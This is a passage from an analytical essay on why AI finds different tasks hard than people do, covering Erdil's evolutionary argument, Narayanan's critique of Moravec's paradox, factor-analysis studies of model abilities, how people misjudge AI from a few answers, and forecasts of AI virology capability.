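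Erdil's argument starts from how little information the genome can hold. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and recording the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities and so taking two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, but the difference hardly affects the argument.) The genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list the brain's connections. Evolution could shape the brain's layout, its ways of learning and some instincts, but each person has to learn the rest.

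Erdil then compares that learning with the training of an AI system. He estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person of about 30 has lived for a billion seconds, so their brain has performed the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Training leading AI systems already took at least that much computation in 2024, and far more data than a person takes in. Since people were still better at many things, Erdil concludes that the brain must have better ways of learning them, and that its advantage should be largest for skills that evolution has selected for over a long time.

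The data comparison works for language but not for robots. A robot may learn a chore from a few hundred demonstrations, while an adult has been handling objects for decades. So robots could be clumsy because they have had too little practice, even if the brain's ways of learning movement were no better than theirs. Erdil also acknowledges assuming that evolution had better designs left to find.

Erdil's most original argument is that AI should automate a task sooner when people with equal training differ more widely in how well they do it. Given enough time, natural selection tends to spread a good design to everyone, which leaves little variation. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's for genetic reasons, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge difficulty by such gaps, so they think the mathematics is harder, but Erdil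 takes the gap as a sign that it is easier for machines.

This rule is hard to apply because the size of the gap between people depends on the unit of measurement. An ordinary runner takes about twice as long as the record holder to finish a half marathon, which makes running look like a low-variance skill. But the gap between the same two runners is enormous when measured by their chances of winning the race. No common scale exists for comparing running times with the number of theorems proved. Erdil offers the rule as one signal among many.

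### Erdil's predictions two years later

In December 2024, Erdil predicted which kinds of work AI would automate early and which late:

| Work | Prediction | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in mathematics and science | Early | Correct for mathematics |
| Software engineering | Early | Correct |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Correct for pictures, unclear for novels |
| Parts of senior management | Early | Hard to check |
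| Surgery | Late | Correct so far |
| Car repair and plumbing | Late | Correct so far |

The evidence on software includes figures from the research organization METR, which measures how long skilled humans need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) notes that this time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. The forecast for management is hard to check because Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive while people kept the jobs.

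Human surgeons remotely controlled the robots in ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026), according to *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026), so the surgeries are weaker evidence against him than the headline suggests. By September a robot had completed a complex procedure on experimental tissue, but surgeons still controlled the operations in hospitals, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). Hospitals would have reasons to keep surgeons in control even if the robots were better, so any theory would probably have predicted that surgery would be automated late.

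This is a good record, but it is weak evidence for the evolutionary argument, because a forecaster who only extended the trends of 2024 would have made nearly the same predictions. Erdil was writing in the month OpenAI announced o3, five months after AlphaProof came within a point of olympiad gold, and robots were already lagging.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's ideas to about 19,000 job tasks from a US Department of Labor database. Three AI models rated the tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors:

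- how much people differ in performance
- how much training data exists
- how far the task depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words
- how much better the brain's methods are than a neural network's

On average, the models rated management, technical and scientific jobs as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as the least. This agrees with Erdil's list but doesn't test it, because the models were applying Erdil's own criteria. Schaal also acknowledges that the examples in the instructions may have influenced the ratings. One example presented debugging software as a task with abundant data. The models rated online merchants among the most exposed occupations, although an Anthropic model had produced mediocre results when it ran an online shop in an experiment.

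### Narayanan's critique

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that there is a paradox to explain. In an essay of January 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he writes that nobody has ever tested it. He thinks it reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting. His examples fall into four groups:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
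|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is, tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, deciphering lost scripts |

People and machines seem to find opposite things hard if we look only at tasks like soccer, which is easier for people, and web search, which is easier for machines. Researchers have reasons to study both: soccer is a good test because people prove that it can be done, and better web search makes people more productive. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, because programmers solve them every day, and they avoid most tasks that are hard for both, because they see no way to make progress.

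Suppose that each of the four boxes really contains 100 tasks. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are then easy for AI, and so are half of those that are hard for people, so the correlation is 0. Now suppose that researchers discuss every task that is easy for one side only, but just 10 that are easy for both and 10 that are hard for both. When each task is simply easy or hard, the formula for ρ becomes

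ρ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where a is the number of tasks easy for both, b the number easy only for people, c the number easy only for AI, and d the number hard for both. The top is 10 × 10 − 100 × 100 = −9,900 and the bottom is 110² = 12,100, so ρ is about −0.82.

The same selection can turn a positive correlation negative. If 150 tasks are easy for both people and AI, 150 are hard for both, 50 are easy only for people, and 50 are easy only for AI, ρ is 0.5. If researchers overlook nine tenths of the tasks in each of the first two groups, ρ falls to −0.54.

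This calculation shows that selection could produce the paradox, not that it did. The starting value of 0 is an assumption, since nobody has a complete list of tasks to count. *AI Snake Oil Exercises and discussion prompts* (2024), a teaching guide to a book by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, asks what counts as a task. Adding two numbers could be one task or a billion. The guide also asks whether "hard" for AI refers to the computing power a task needs or the human effort needed to build the system.

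Allen Newell (1983) had called the idea a myth five years before *Mind Children*. He traced it to a division between two groups of researchers in the 1950s and 1960s. AI researchers wrote programs that played games and proved theorems. Engineers in another field worked on recognizing letters and sounds, which the AI researchers regarded as intellectually trivial. The idea that recognition was the really difficult part arose in response. Newell may well be right about how the belief arose, but it could still be true.

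One recent benchmark points in the opposite direction from the paradox. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested five models on long tasks that involve operating a computer, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need:

| Estimated human time | Share of tasks hard for AI |
|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

If people and machines found opposite things hard, these percentages would rise as the tasks got shorter. But only 11.1 percent of the tasks that took people under 30 minutes were easy for the models, so a short human time did not guarantee success. That group may contain as few as nine tasks, since its percentages are all exact ninths.

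### Does selection matter to a forecaster?

Forecasters could reply that the neglected tasks don't matter to them. Nobody asks when AI will be able to judge a picture's brightness, so a rule that works for the tasks people do ask about might be good enough. In the example with 220 tasks, a person who always guessed that tasks easy for people are hard for AI, and that tasks hard for people are easy for AI, would be right about 200 of them, or 91 percent.

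However, forecasts are nearly always about tasks that AI can't yet do. In the example, these are the 100 tasks hard only for AI and the 10 hard for both. All 110 are hard for AI now, so there is no difference in machine difficulty for human difficulty to predict. The correlation of −0.82 comes only from comparing tasks that AI can do with tasks it can't, and the forecaster already knows which are which. Predicting which of the 110 tasks AI will be able to do first requires a further assumption, such as Erdil's about variation between people.

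Nearly all the milestones in the 2016 survey were tasks that AI couldn't yet do, and AI hasn't mastered them in order of human difficulty or in the reverse order. It reached the school essay milestone before the Putnam one, as human difficulty would suggest, but it still hasn't reached the laundry milestone, even though people find laundry easier.

A task can also suddenly stop being hard for AI. Recognizing objects in photographs was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when deep learning greatly improved computer vision. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s and mainly lacked fast graphics chips. Moravec knew about neural networks in 1991 but listed them among the fads that produce simple demonstrations and then fail on real problems. He had good reasons to think vision was hard, but those reasons didn't help him predict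 how researchers would solve it.

### Is reasoning easy for AI after all?

Narayanan also disputes the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks. These programs worked only in small worlds with fully specified rules. Reasoning about the real world requires common sense, which believers in the paradox agree is hard for AI. In January 2026, Narayanan considered reasoning that could replace experts in law or scientific research "still very much unsolved" and called superhuman AI reasoning a myth.

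That judgment was out of date for mathematics by October, when OpenAI's models had fully solved more than 200 open problems, including some that specialists had worked on for decades. Finding a new proof is much more open than chess because it requires choosing among unlimited possible constructions. Narayanan could still say that mathematics isn't open-ended in his sense, since it has exact rules, as chess does. But a forecaster who had taken his warning about research to include mathematics would have been wrong within ten months.

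The results also count against his speculation that abstract reasoning might not be a separate skill, and that nobody could learn it without the older abilities it builds on. Language models now prove research theorems, although robots still struggle to handle shirts. If reasoning does need those older abilities, models seem able to acquire enough of them without a body.

Law and medicine are better tests of his view. A model can play millions of games of chess and immediately learn who won each, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and immediately learn which are good. In medicine, a model may also be limited by gaps in human knowledge. People face these obstacles too, and they have nothing to do with evolution.

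Narayanan has the same doubt about robots. People who trust the paradox may assume that household robots are far off, but he thinks a breakthrough could prove them wrong as suddenly as one did in computer vision.

### Data and automatic checks

The comparison between chess and law suggests another rule, that machines improve fastest where they have plenty of data and an automatic way to check their results. The age of a skill would then matter mainly because people seldom write down what they do without thinking.

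Mineault and colleagues develop this idea, arguing that AI has a jagged profile of strengths and weaknesses, unlike any person's, because progress stalls where data and measurements are scarce. Text and images record what people did but rarely what went on in their minds. They call the abilities that such records leave out "cognitive dark matter". These include noticing one's own mistakes, dropping a failed strategy, learning continually, thinking of new explanations, and understanding other people's feelings.

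For example, the researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page with three chess problems, each solvable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but they often set up impossible positions. A chess program already in the code could have caught these mistakes automatically. When the researchers pointed out the errors to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it kept using the same approach and didn't use the chess program to check the positions.

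The researchers also surveyed 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used to present their models in late 2025. Only two clearly tested the abilities that AI research has explored least. An AI model classified the benchmarks, though the researchers repeated the classification 50 times to check whether it was stable.

Their third piece of evidence concerns long tasks. If a solver has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, its success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. The researchers estimated how steeply it actually falls for models and for people. The table applies their curves to tasks longer than those a solver completes half the time:

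| Solver | Twice as long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of a fatal mistake | 25% | 0.1% |
| Leading models since GPT-4 | 33% | 4% |
| People | 41% | 20% |

Mineault and colleagues suggest that people do better than models on the longest tasks because they monitor their own work and recover from errors. But the human curve is based on only two data points, and some people may have failed because they gave up. Despite this gap, the length of task that models complete half the time grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos, while the shape of their curve stayed about the same.

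Another of their examples was soon outdated. In a paper dated August 3, 2026, they cited the ARC-AGI tests as evidence that models struggle to adapt to unfamiliar rules. A month later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when its reasoning was kept between moves. This result fits their claim that progress follows measurement, since ARC-AGI had given developers a target. It gives less support to their proposed remedy of training models on recordings of people's brain activity and thought processes, because the models seem to have improved without it.

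The data account can also explain any failure afterward, because someone can always say that the data were too thin. Forecasters who use it have to measure the data and checks in advance and estimate how much more developers will pay for. Figure, for example, is paying for a billion dollars' worth of filmed chores.

### Cases that separate the accounts

Erdil's theory also includes data, so it often makes the same predictions as the data account. Both predict that machines will handle mathematics and software early and plumbing late. Only cases where evolution and data lead to different predictions can show which matters more.

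| Case | Expected from evolution | Expected from data and checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing faces and objects | Late | Early | Early |
| Running and folding laundry | Running later | Running earlier | Running earlier |
| Counting letters | Early | Early | Late |
| Law and mathematics | Similar dates | Law later | Not settled |

Mineault and colleagues now place face recognition in their highest category of AI ability, above logical reasoning. On the evolutionary account, it should have been among the last skills machines learned, because it is old and nearly everyone has it, but the internet supplied huge numbers of photographs to learn from. Running is also far older than anything people do with cloth, but robots can practice running in simulation far more easily than handling cloth.

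Defenders of the evolutionary account can reasonably reply that the robots in Beijing ran on a course their teams had mapped, which takes far less agility than an animal shows on rough ground. They can also point out that machines needed far more examples than a child does to learn to recognize objects, and that a teenager can learn to drive in about a dozen hours. Evolution may therefore help explain how much data a machine needs for a skill, even if the supply of data determines when the machine learns it.

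Counting letters doesn't fit either account. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have refined it, and a one-line program can check the answer. Models still miscounted letters for years, partly because they received text as tokens, which don't show how words are spelled. The form of a system's input can make a task hard regardless of the task's history or the amount of data.

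Law could provide a clearer test. Like mathematics, it is a recent skill with a wide gap between average and outstanding performers, so Erdil's rule gives no reason to expect machines to master it much later than mathematics. Narayanan's point about feedback does give a reason to expect that delay. The test would have to compare the quality of legal arguments, since rules about who may practice law could keep lawyers employed even if machines argued as well as they do.

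Novel writing could show whether plentiful data or exact checks matter more. Models have an enormous number of novels to learn from, but no program can reliably tell a good novel from a bad one. If AI soon writes novels as good as the best human ones, plentiful data may be enough without an exact check.

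## Does success at one hard task show that an AI can do easier ones?

Without a reliable rule for which tasks are hard for machines, people often judge an AI system by what it has already done. They judge one another the same way. An employer who hires someone with a doctorate in mathematics doesn't check whether they can add up a restaurant bill. This reasoning nearly always works when judging people, but it has repeatedly led people to trust AI systems too much or too little.

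### The general factor in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, a single dimension of difference between people that affects their scores on every test. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in people's scores.

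The two figures are linked. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the share of the variation that lies along the largest dimension is

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If twelve tests all correlate with one another at 0.45, a single general factor accounts for about 50 percent of the variation in scores. The rest is specific to single tests or small groups of them, so a person with an excellent vocabulary may be poor at rotating shapes in their head. Psychologists also disagree about whether the general factor is a real capacity of the brain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes an alternative from 1916, in which each test draws on many small abilities and scores correlate because the tests have some of these abilities in common.

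Even with a correlation of only 0.5, it is reasonable to trust the mathematician with the bill, partly because addition is easy for almost everyone. Suppose one person in ten passes a hard test and nine in ten pass an easy one. If ability on both tests follows a bell curve and the correlation is 0.5, someone who passes the hard test has a better than 99 percent chance of passing the easy one. With no correlation, the chance would still be 90 percent. The inference therefore relies both on people's abilities being correlated and on the same tasks being easy for most people.

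### The general factor in language models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They concluded that three dimensions, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and predicting text, described the scores better than one. These accounted for 82 percent of the variation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text.

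Ilić and Gignac, by contrast, found one dominant dimension. Across 591 models and 12 tests, the average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation. The two studies' results differ partly because they used different tasks and different statistical rules for deciding how many dimensions to keep. The other study also had only 29 models, which is very few for an analysis of 27 tasks.

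More recent studies mostly find that a single dimension accounts for a large share of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79 percent for 96 configurations on twelve benchmarks, where a model can appear at several reasoning settings. Krakauer found 90 percent, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks. These studies used somewhat different methods, so the differences between their figures may mean little, but all the figures are well above the 40 to 50 percent found in people.

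Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports one large dimension, and a second that was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on the second dimension were good at working as agents but bad at vision and possibly at mathematics.

Some of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. The typical test in Ilić and Gignac's study had 300 questions, enough to give a very precise score but far more than a person could answer without tiring. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, so together they covered a narrower range of skills than a good intelligence test does.

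Models also differ greatly in size and age. If a psychologist tested five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together, vocabulary would correlate strongly with how far they could jump, because the older children would do better at both. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor in models is often just a stand-in for their size. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks.

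Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on Zhu's main dimension. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the main dimension's share of the variation shared across benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the drop was uncertain enough that there may have been no real change. The main dimension still accounted for most of the shared variation, so the general factor in models probably isn't only a matter of newer models being better at everything.

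### Why a strong model can fail at an easy task

The models and scores in this table are invented. The last two columns show the scores rescaled so that each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Model | Olympiad problems | Clock reading | Olympiad, rescaled | Clocks, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | −1 | −1 |
| B | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 80% | 40% | 1 | 1 |

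The correlation between scores on the two tests is exactly 1, so the general factor is as strong as it can be. Yet every model does better on olympiad problems than on clocks, while nearly any person would do better on clocks. Someone who knows only that model C is the best at mathematics can correctly predict that it is also the best at reading clocks, even though it misreads most of them.

A factor analysis can't reveal this problem because it uses rescaled scores. Researchers rescale benchmarks because one may report percentages and another a rating like those used in chess. After rescaling, the two columns in the table are identical, and you can no longer see that the clock scores were lower. A general factor can therefore show which model is stronger, but not which task is easier.

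Passing the hard test is much weaker evidence that a model can pass the easy one than it is for a person. Suppose that one model in ten passes the olympiad test and one in ten passes the clock test. With a correlation of 0.73, a model that passes the olympiad test has only about an even chance of passing the clock test. For people the chance was more than 99 percent, even though the correlation between their abilities was lower. The difference arises because reading clocks is easy for people but hard for models.

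Haznitrama and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in real models. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models and compared their scores with those of small groups of people. In one test, the solver looks for a token hidden in one of several boxes. Each time the solver finds it, the token moves to a box it hasn't been in before. The 11 people who took this test scored an average of 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so most of their difficulty was in remembering.

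The models always had that record, but several scored near zero on the hardest version, which used only pictures. In one case, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of what the picture already showed. Eight of the ten models had a pattern of difficulty that was unrelated to the human pattern or partly reversed. Each model's correlation with the human pattern is uncertain because there were so few people and test versions, but the contrast on the box test is large.

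### How people judge a model from a few answers

People who use a language model rarely see its benchmark scores, so they guess how it would do on some questions from how it answered others. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate. They changed it mainly when the questions seemed related.

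Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user tries both models and correctly concludes that the first can do only arithmetic. After seeing the second solve multivariable problems, the user concludes that it can do all three subjects. If the user has one question in each subject, the first model receives only the arithmetic question and gets it right, while the second receives all three and gets the single-variable question wrong.

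The second model is less useful than the first if a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one is worth −c, the first model is worth 1 and the second is worth 2 − c, which is less than 1 whenever c is greater than 1.

The results followed the same pattern. When mistakes mattered little, larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident. The researchers predicted which questions people would entrust to each model, using a program trained on the survey answers to predict how people's expectations would change. Nobody in the study handed work to a model.

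*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people use human difficulty to predict how well an AI will do. The study used 414 school mathematics problems, of which ChatGPT solved 82 percent and people solved 67 percent on average. ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how many people had solved it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, but their expectations fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. They also lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed a problem that people find easy, and raised them more after it solved one that people find hard.

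In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw each result. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. Participants then assigned ten easy and ten hard problems. The best choice was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would produce 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 from giving everything to the AI and 10.1 from giving everything to people.

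Only 55 percent of participants made the best choice when the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 73 percent when the researchers presented it as a neutral black box. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that making an AI seem human encourages people to assume that its abilities follow the same pattern as a person's.

Other experiments have found similar results. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. That study concerns choices rather than abilities, but the mistake is similar.

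### From olympiad gold to office work

A person who wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could probably learn most office jobs, but a gold-medal score is weak evidence that an AI system can do office work. AI systems first reached such scores in July 2025. Three months later, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to complete. The best agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5 percent of the projects.

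That agent wasn't one of the systems that had won gold, but the index tested the best agents available at the time, and they failed at nearly all the work. Freelance projects can require many steps, several kinds of files and a sense of what the client wants, while an olympiad problem fits on a page and has a proof that mathematicians can check.

Mathematics scores help predict which models will be better at office work. Four of the benchmarks in Zhu's study represent professional work and the use of software tools. Zhu predicted the models' scores on each of these from their average on the other eleven benchmarks, and the predictions accounted for 77 percent of the differences between models. The eleven included the other three work benchmarks, which made the prediction easier. But even a perfect ranking of the models leaves out how often they succeed. The best model could complete 2 percent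 of projects or 90 percent, and the ranking would be the same.

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at the Boston Consulting Group in 2023. On 18 ordinary consulting tasks, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results than those without it. The researchers also designed a task beyond GPT-4's ability, in which consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands to back. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to give the right answer than those who worked without it.

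Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between what AI can and can't do a jagged frontier, because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the current use of "jaggedness" to Dell'Acqua's study. The 19-point gap measures how much harm misplaced trust can do, but not how often it happens, since the researchers chose the task because GPT-4 would get it wrong. Many of the consultants didn't notice that the AI's advice was bad, even though they were experienced professionals.

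### From letter counting to reasoning

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model can't reason because it can't count the letters in "strawberry". That inference would be sound for a person. In the Rasch model, which places ability and difficulty on one scale, a failure is strong evidence of low ability only when the question is easy.

| Question | Strong solver fails | Weak solver fails | Chance that a solver who failed is weak |
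|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty −3) | 0.7% | 26.9% | 98% |
| Hard (difficulty 3) | 73.1% | 99.3% | 58% |

Failing a question is very strong evidence that a solver is weak if the question is easy for it, but almost none if the question is hard. Counting letters was closer to a hard question for a language model that received words as tokens. When a chatbot miscounted the r's in "strawberry", the failure was therefore weak evidence about its other abilities, although people who saw it treated the question as easy.

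Later events also contradicted the inference. GPT-5 was still miscounting letters a month after another OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level at the olympiad.

Such failures affect how people use AI, even when they are no worse for the user than other mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from an otherwise accurate parenting-advice chatbot. Some answers involved a misunderstanding that a reasonable person might have had, and others were bizarre. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless. Afterward, 39 percent of the parents who saw the bizarre answers chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of those who saw the understandable ones.

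The parents reacted as they sensibly would to a human adviser. If an adviser answered a question about car seats by talking about baby food, a parent would be right to doubt that the adviser was paying attention. A language model can make that mistake and still answer most other questions well. But the parents' reaction is partly right, because a bizarre mistake shows that the model can fail where a user wouldn't think to check.

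### Are the profiles becoming less jagged?

If models' weakest areas catch up with their strongest, success at one task will become better evidence about others. The Remote Labor Index gives some reason to expect them to catch up. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent on the index, up from the best agent's 2.5 percent thirteen months earlier. A second professional would probably fall short of the first on some projects, so the human level is below 100 percent, and the remaining gap is less than 58.7 percentage points.

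The same results also show how uneven the models still are. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 21 percent of the freelance projects, although it had solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games two months earlier. A forecaster who saw only the game scores would have had no reason to expect it to fail on so many projects.

A large improvement in a weak area doesn't by itself make a profile less jagged, because the strong areas improve too. While the Remote Labor Index score was rising, AI went from olympiad problems to open research problems. Comparing such different changes requires a common scale. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose one based on human performance. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, z, shows how far the model is above or below people. They limit it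 to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extraordinary ability can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the spread of these values over N tasks:

J = √(Σ(z − z̄)² / N)

Here z̄ is the average of the z values. A model that is better than people by the same margin at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is equally worse at everything. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tasks, the AIME mathematics contest and the first version of ARC-AGI:

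| Model | z for mathematics | z for visual puzzles | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is less jagged on these two tasks because it improved more on the visual puzzles, but there was almost no room to improve in mathematics, where the score was already 14.25 out of 15. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, and getting better at mathematics after that wouldn't change it. If the mathematics test had consisted of research problems, the index might have risen instead. Morris and colleagues present the figures only as a worked example, and two tasks can't show whether models in general are becoming less jagged.

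Krakauer argues that newer models are becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share was 80 percent among seven models from the next six months, and 64 percent among four later ones, which included the first models trained to reason at length. The last figure is weak evidence because four models can differ from one another in only three independent ways, so one dimension would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

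Another limitation of Krakauer's figures is that they measure how models differ from one another, not how they differ from people. If every model were excellent at mathematics and poor at reading clocks, as in the invented table, the largest dimension could account for all the variation among models even though every model had a jagged profile. Models could also become more specialized while each came closer to the profile of some human specialist.

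The psychological tests compare models with people more directly. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models, shared the human pattern of difficulty. Their rank correlations with that pattern were 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as the typical correlation between two people (0.79). This could mean that models' pattern of difficulty comes to match people's as the models improve. But the evidence comes from two models and a few versions of the tests, and GPT-5 still did much worse with pictures alone than with pictures and text.

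## How does judging by human difficulty distort forecasts of dangerous capabilities?

Judging AI by human difficulty can lead forecasters to underestimate dangerous capabilities. Few people can break into a well-defended computer network or have the training to make a virus in a laboratory, and this rarity has protected everyone else. Forecasters who assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines may conclude that AI won't help much with such work until it matches rare experts, or that a chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word can't be dangerous yet. Both have been poor predictions of AI's abilities in written virology knowledge, parts of hacking and persuasion by text. In hands-on laboratory work, though, AI helped novices much less than forecasters expected.

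### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky (2017) described similar reasoning among AI experts in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He wrote that heads of AI labs tended to give three reasons for thinking that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, was decades away. They didn't know how to build it with the tools they had, even existing systems took them great effort, and they saw every day how stupid those systems were. The first two reasons are about how hard the work is for today's researchers, and the third takes the systems' stupidity as a sign that AGI is far off.

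Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI couldn't achieve within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers, one being a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The silence suggests that the panel had judged the distance to AGI by how impressive it seemed, without a clear idea of what machines would do first.

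An AI's failures at easy tasks are also poor evidence that it is safe. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus doubts that Mythos is AGI and mentions that ChatGPT can't reliably run a timer, but he says AI doesn't have to be AGI to cause harm. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay explained why harm could come before AGI. If AI reaches human level in one ability at a time, it will probably far surpass people in the early ones before it matches them in the last.

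The essay's title refers to a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of the time when they were with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave, and that no AI achievement will make it socially acceptable to respond to AGI in the same way.

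Grace (2021) replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that people rarely wait for a single signal. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people raise the problem early and risk embarrassment.

Another reply is that a distant forecast made just before a breakthrough is weak evidence of bad reasoning. A reader compared a breakthrough to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20. Similarly, if a breakthrough has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, a perfect forecaster will say every year that the median is about 14 years away, until it happens. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of bad reasoning.

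### Virology on paper

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The median respondent thought AI wouldn't match the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

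SecureBio's virology test seems to require rare expertise. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that virologists wrote the 322 questions from their own laboratory experience, and that SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Virologists got 22.1 percent right on questions chosen to suit their specialties. o3 got 43.8 percent right on the whole test and outscored 94 percent of the virologists on the questions chosen for them.

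SecureBio thinks the models do well because the answers reflect a consensus among specialists, whose knowledge is scattered across papers, patents and online forums. As in mathematics, a model can draw on far more of this writing than one person could read in a career.

Judging by human difficulty probably contributed to the late forecasts, but there are two other likely causes. One is that respondents didn't know how capable existing models were. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was already better than the median virologist, but SecureBio discovered this only when it ran the test later, and was surprised. Matching the best team is harder than matching the median virologist, but respondents who knew of Gemini's result would probably have given earlier dates.

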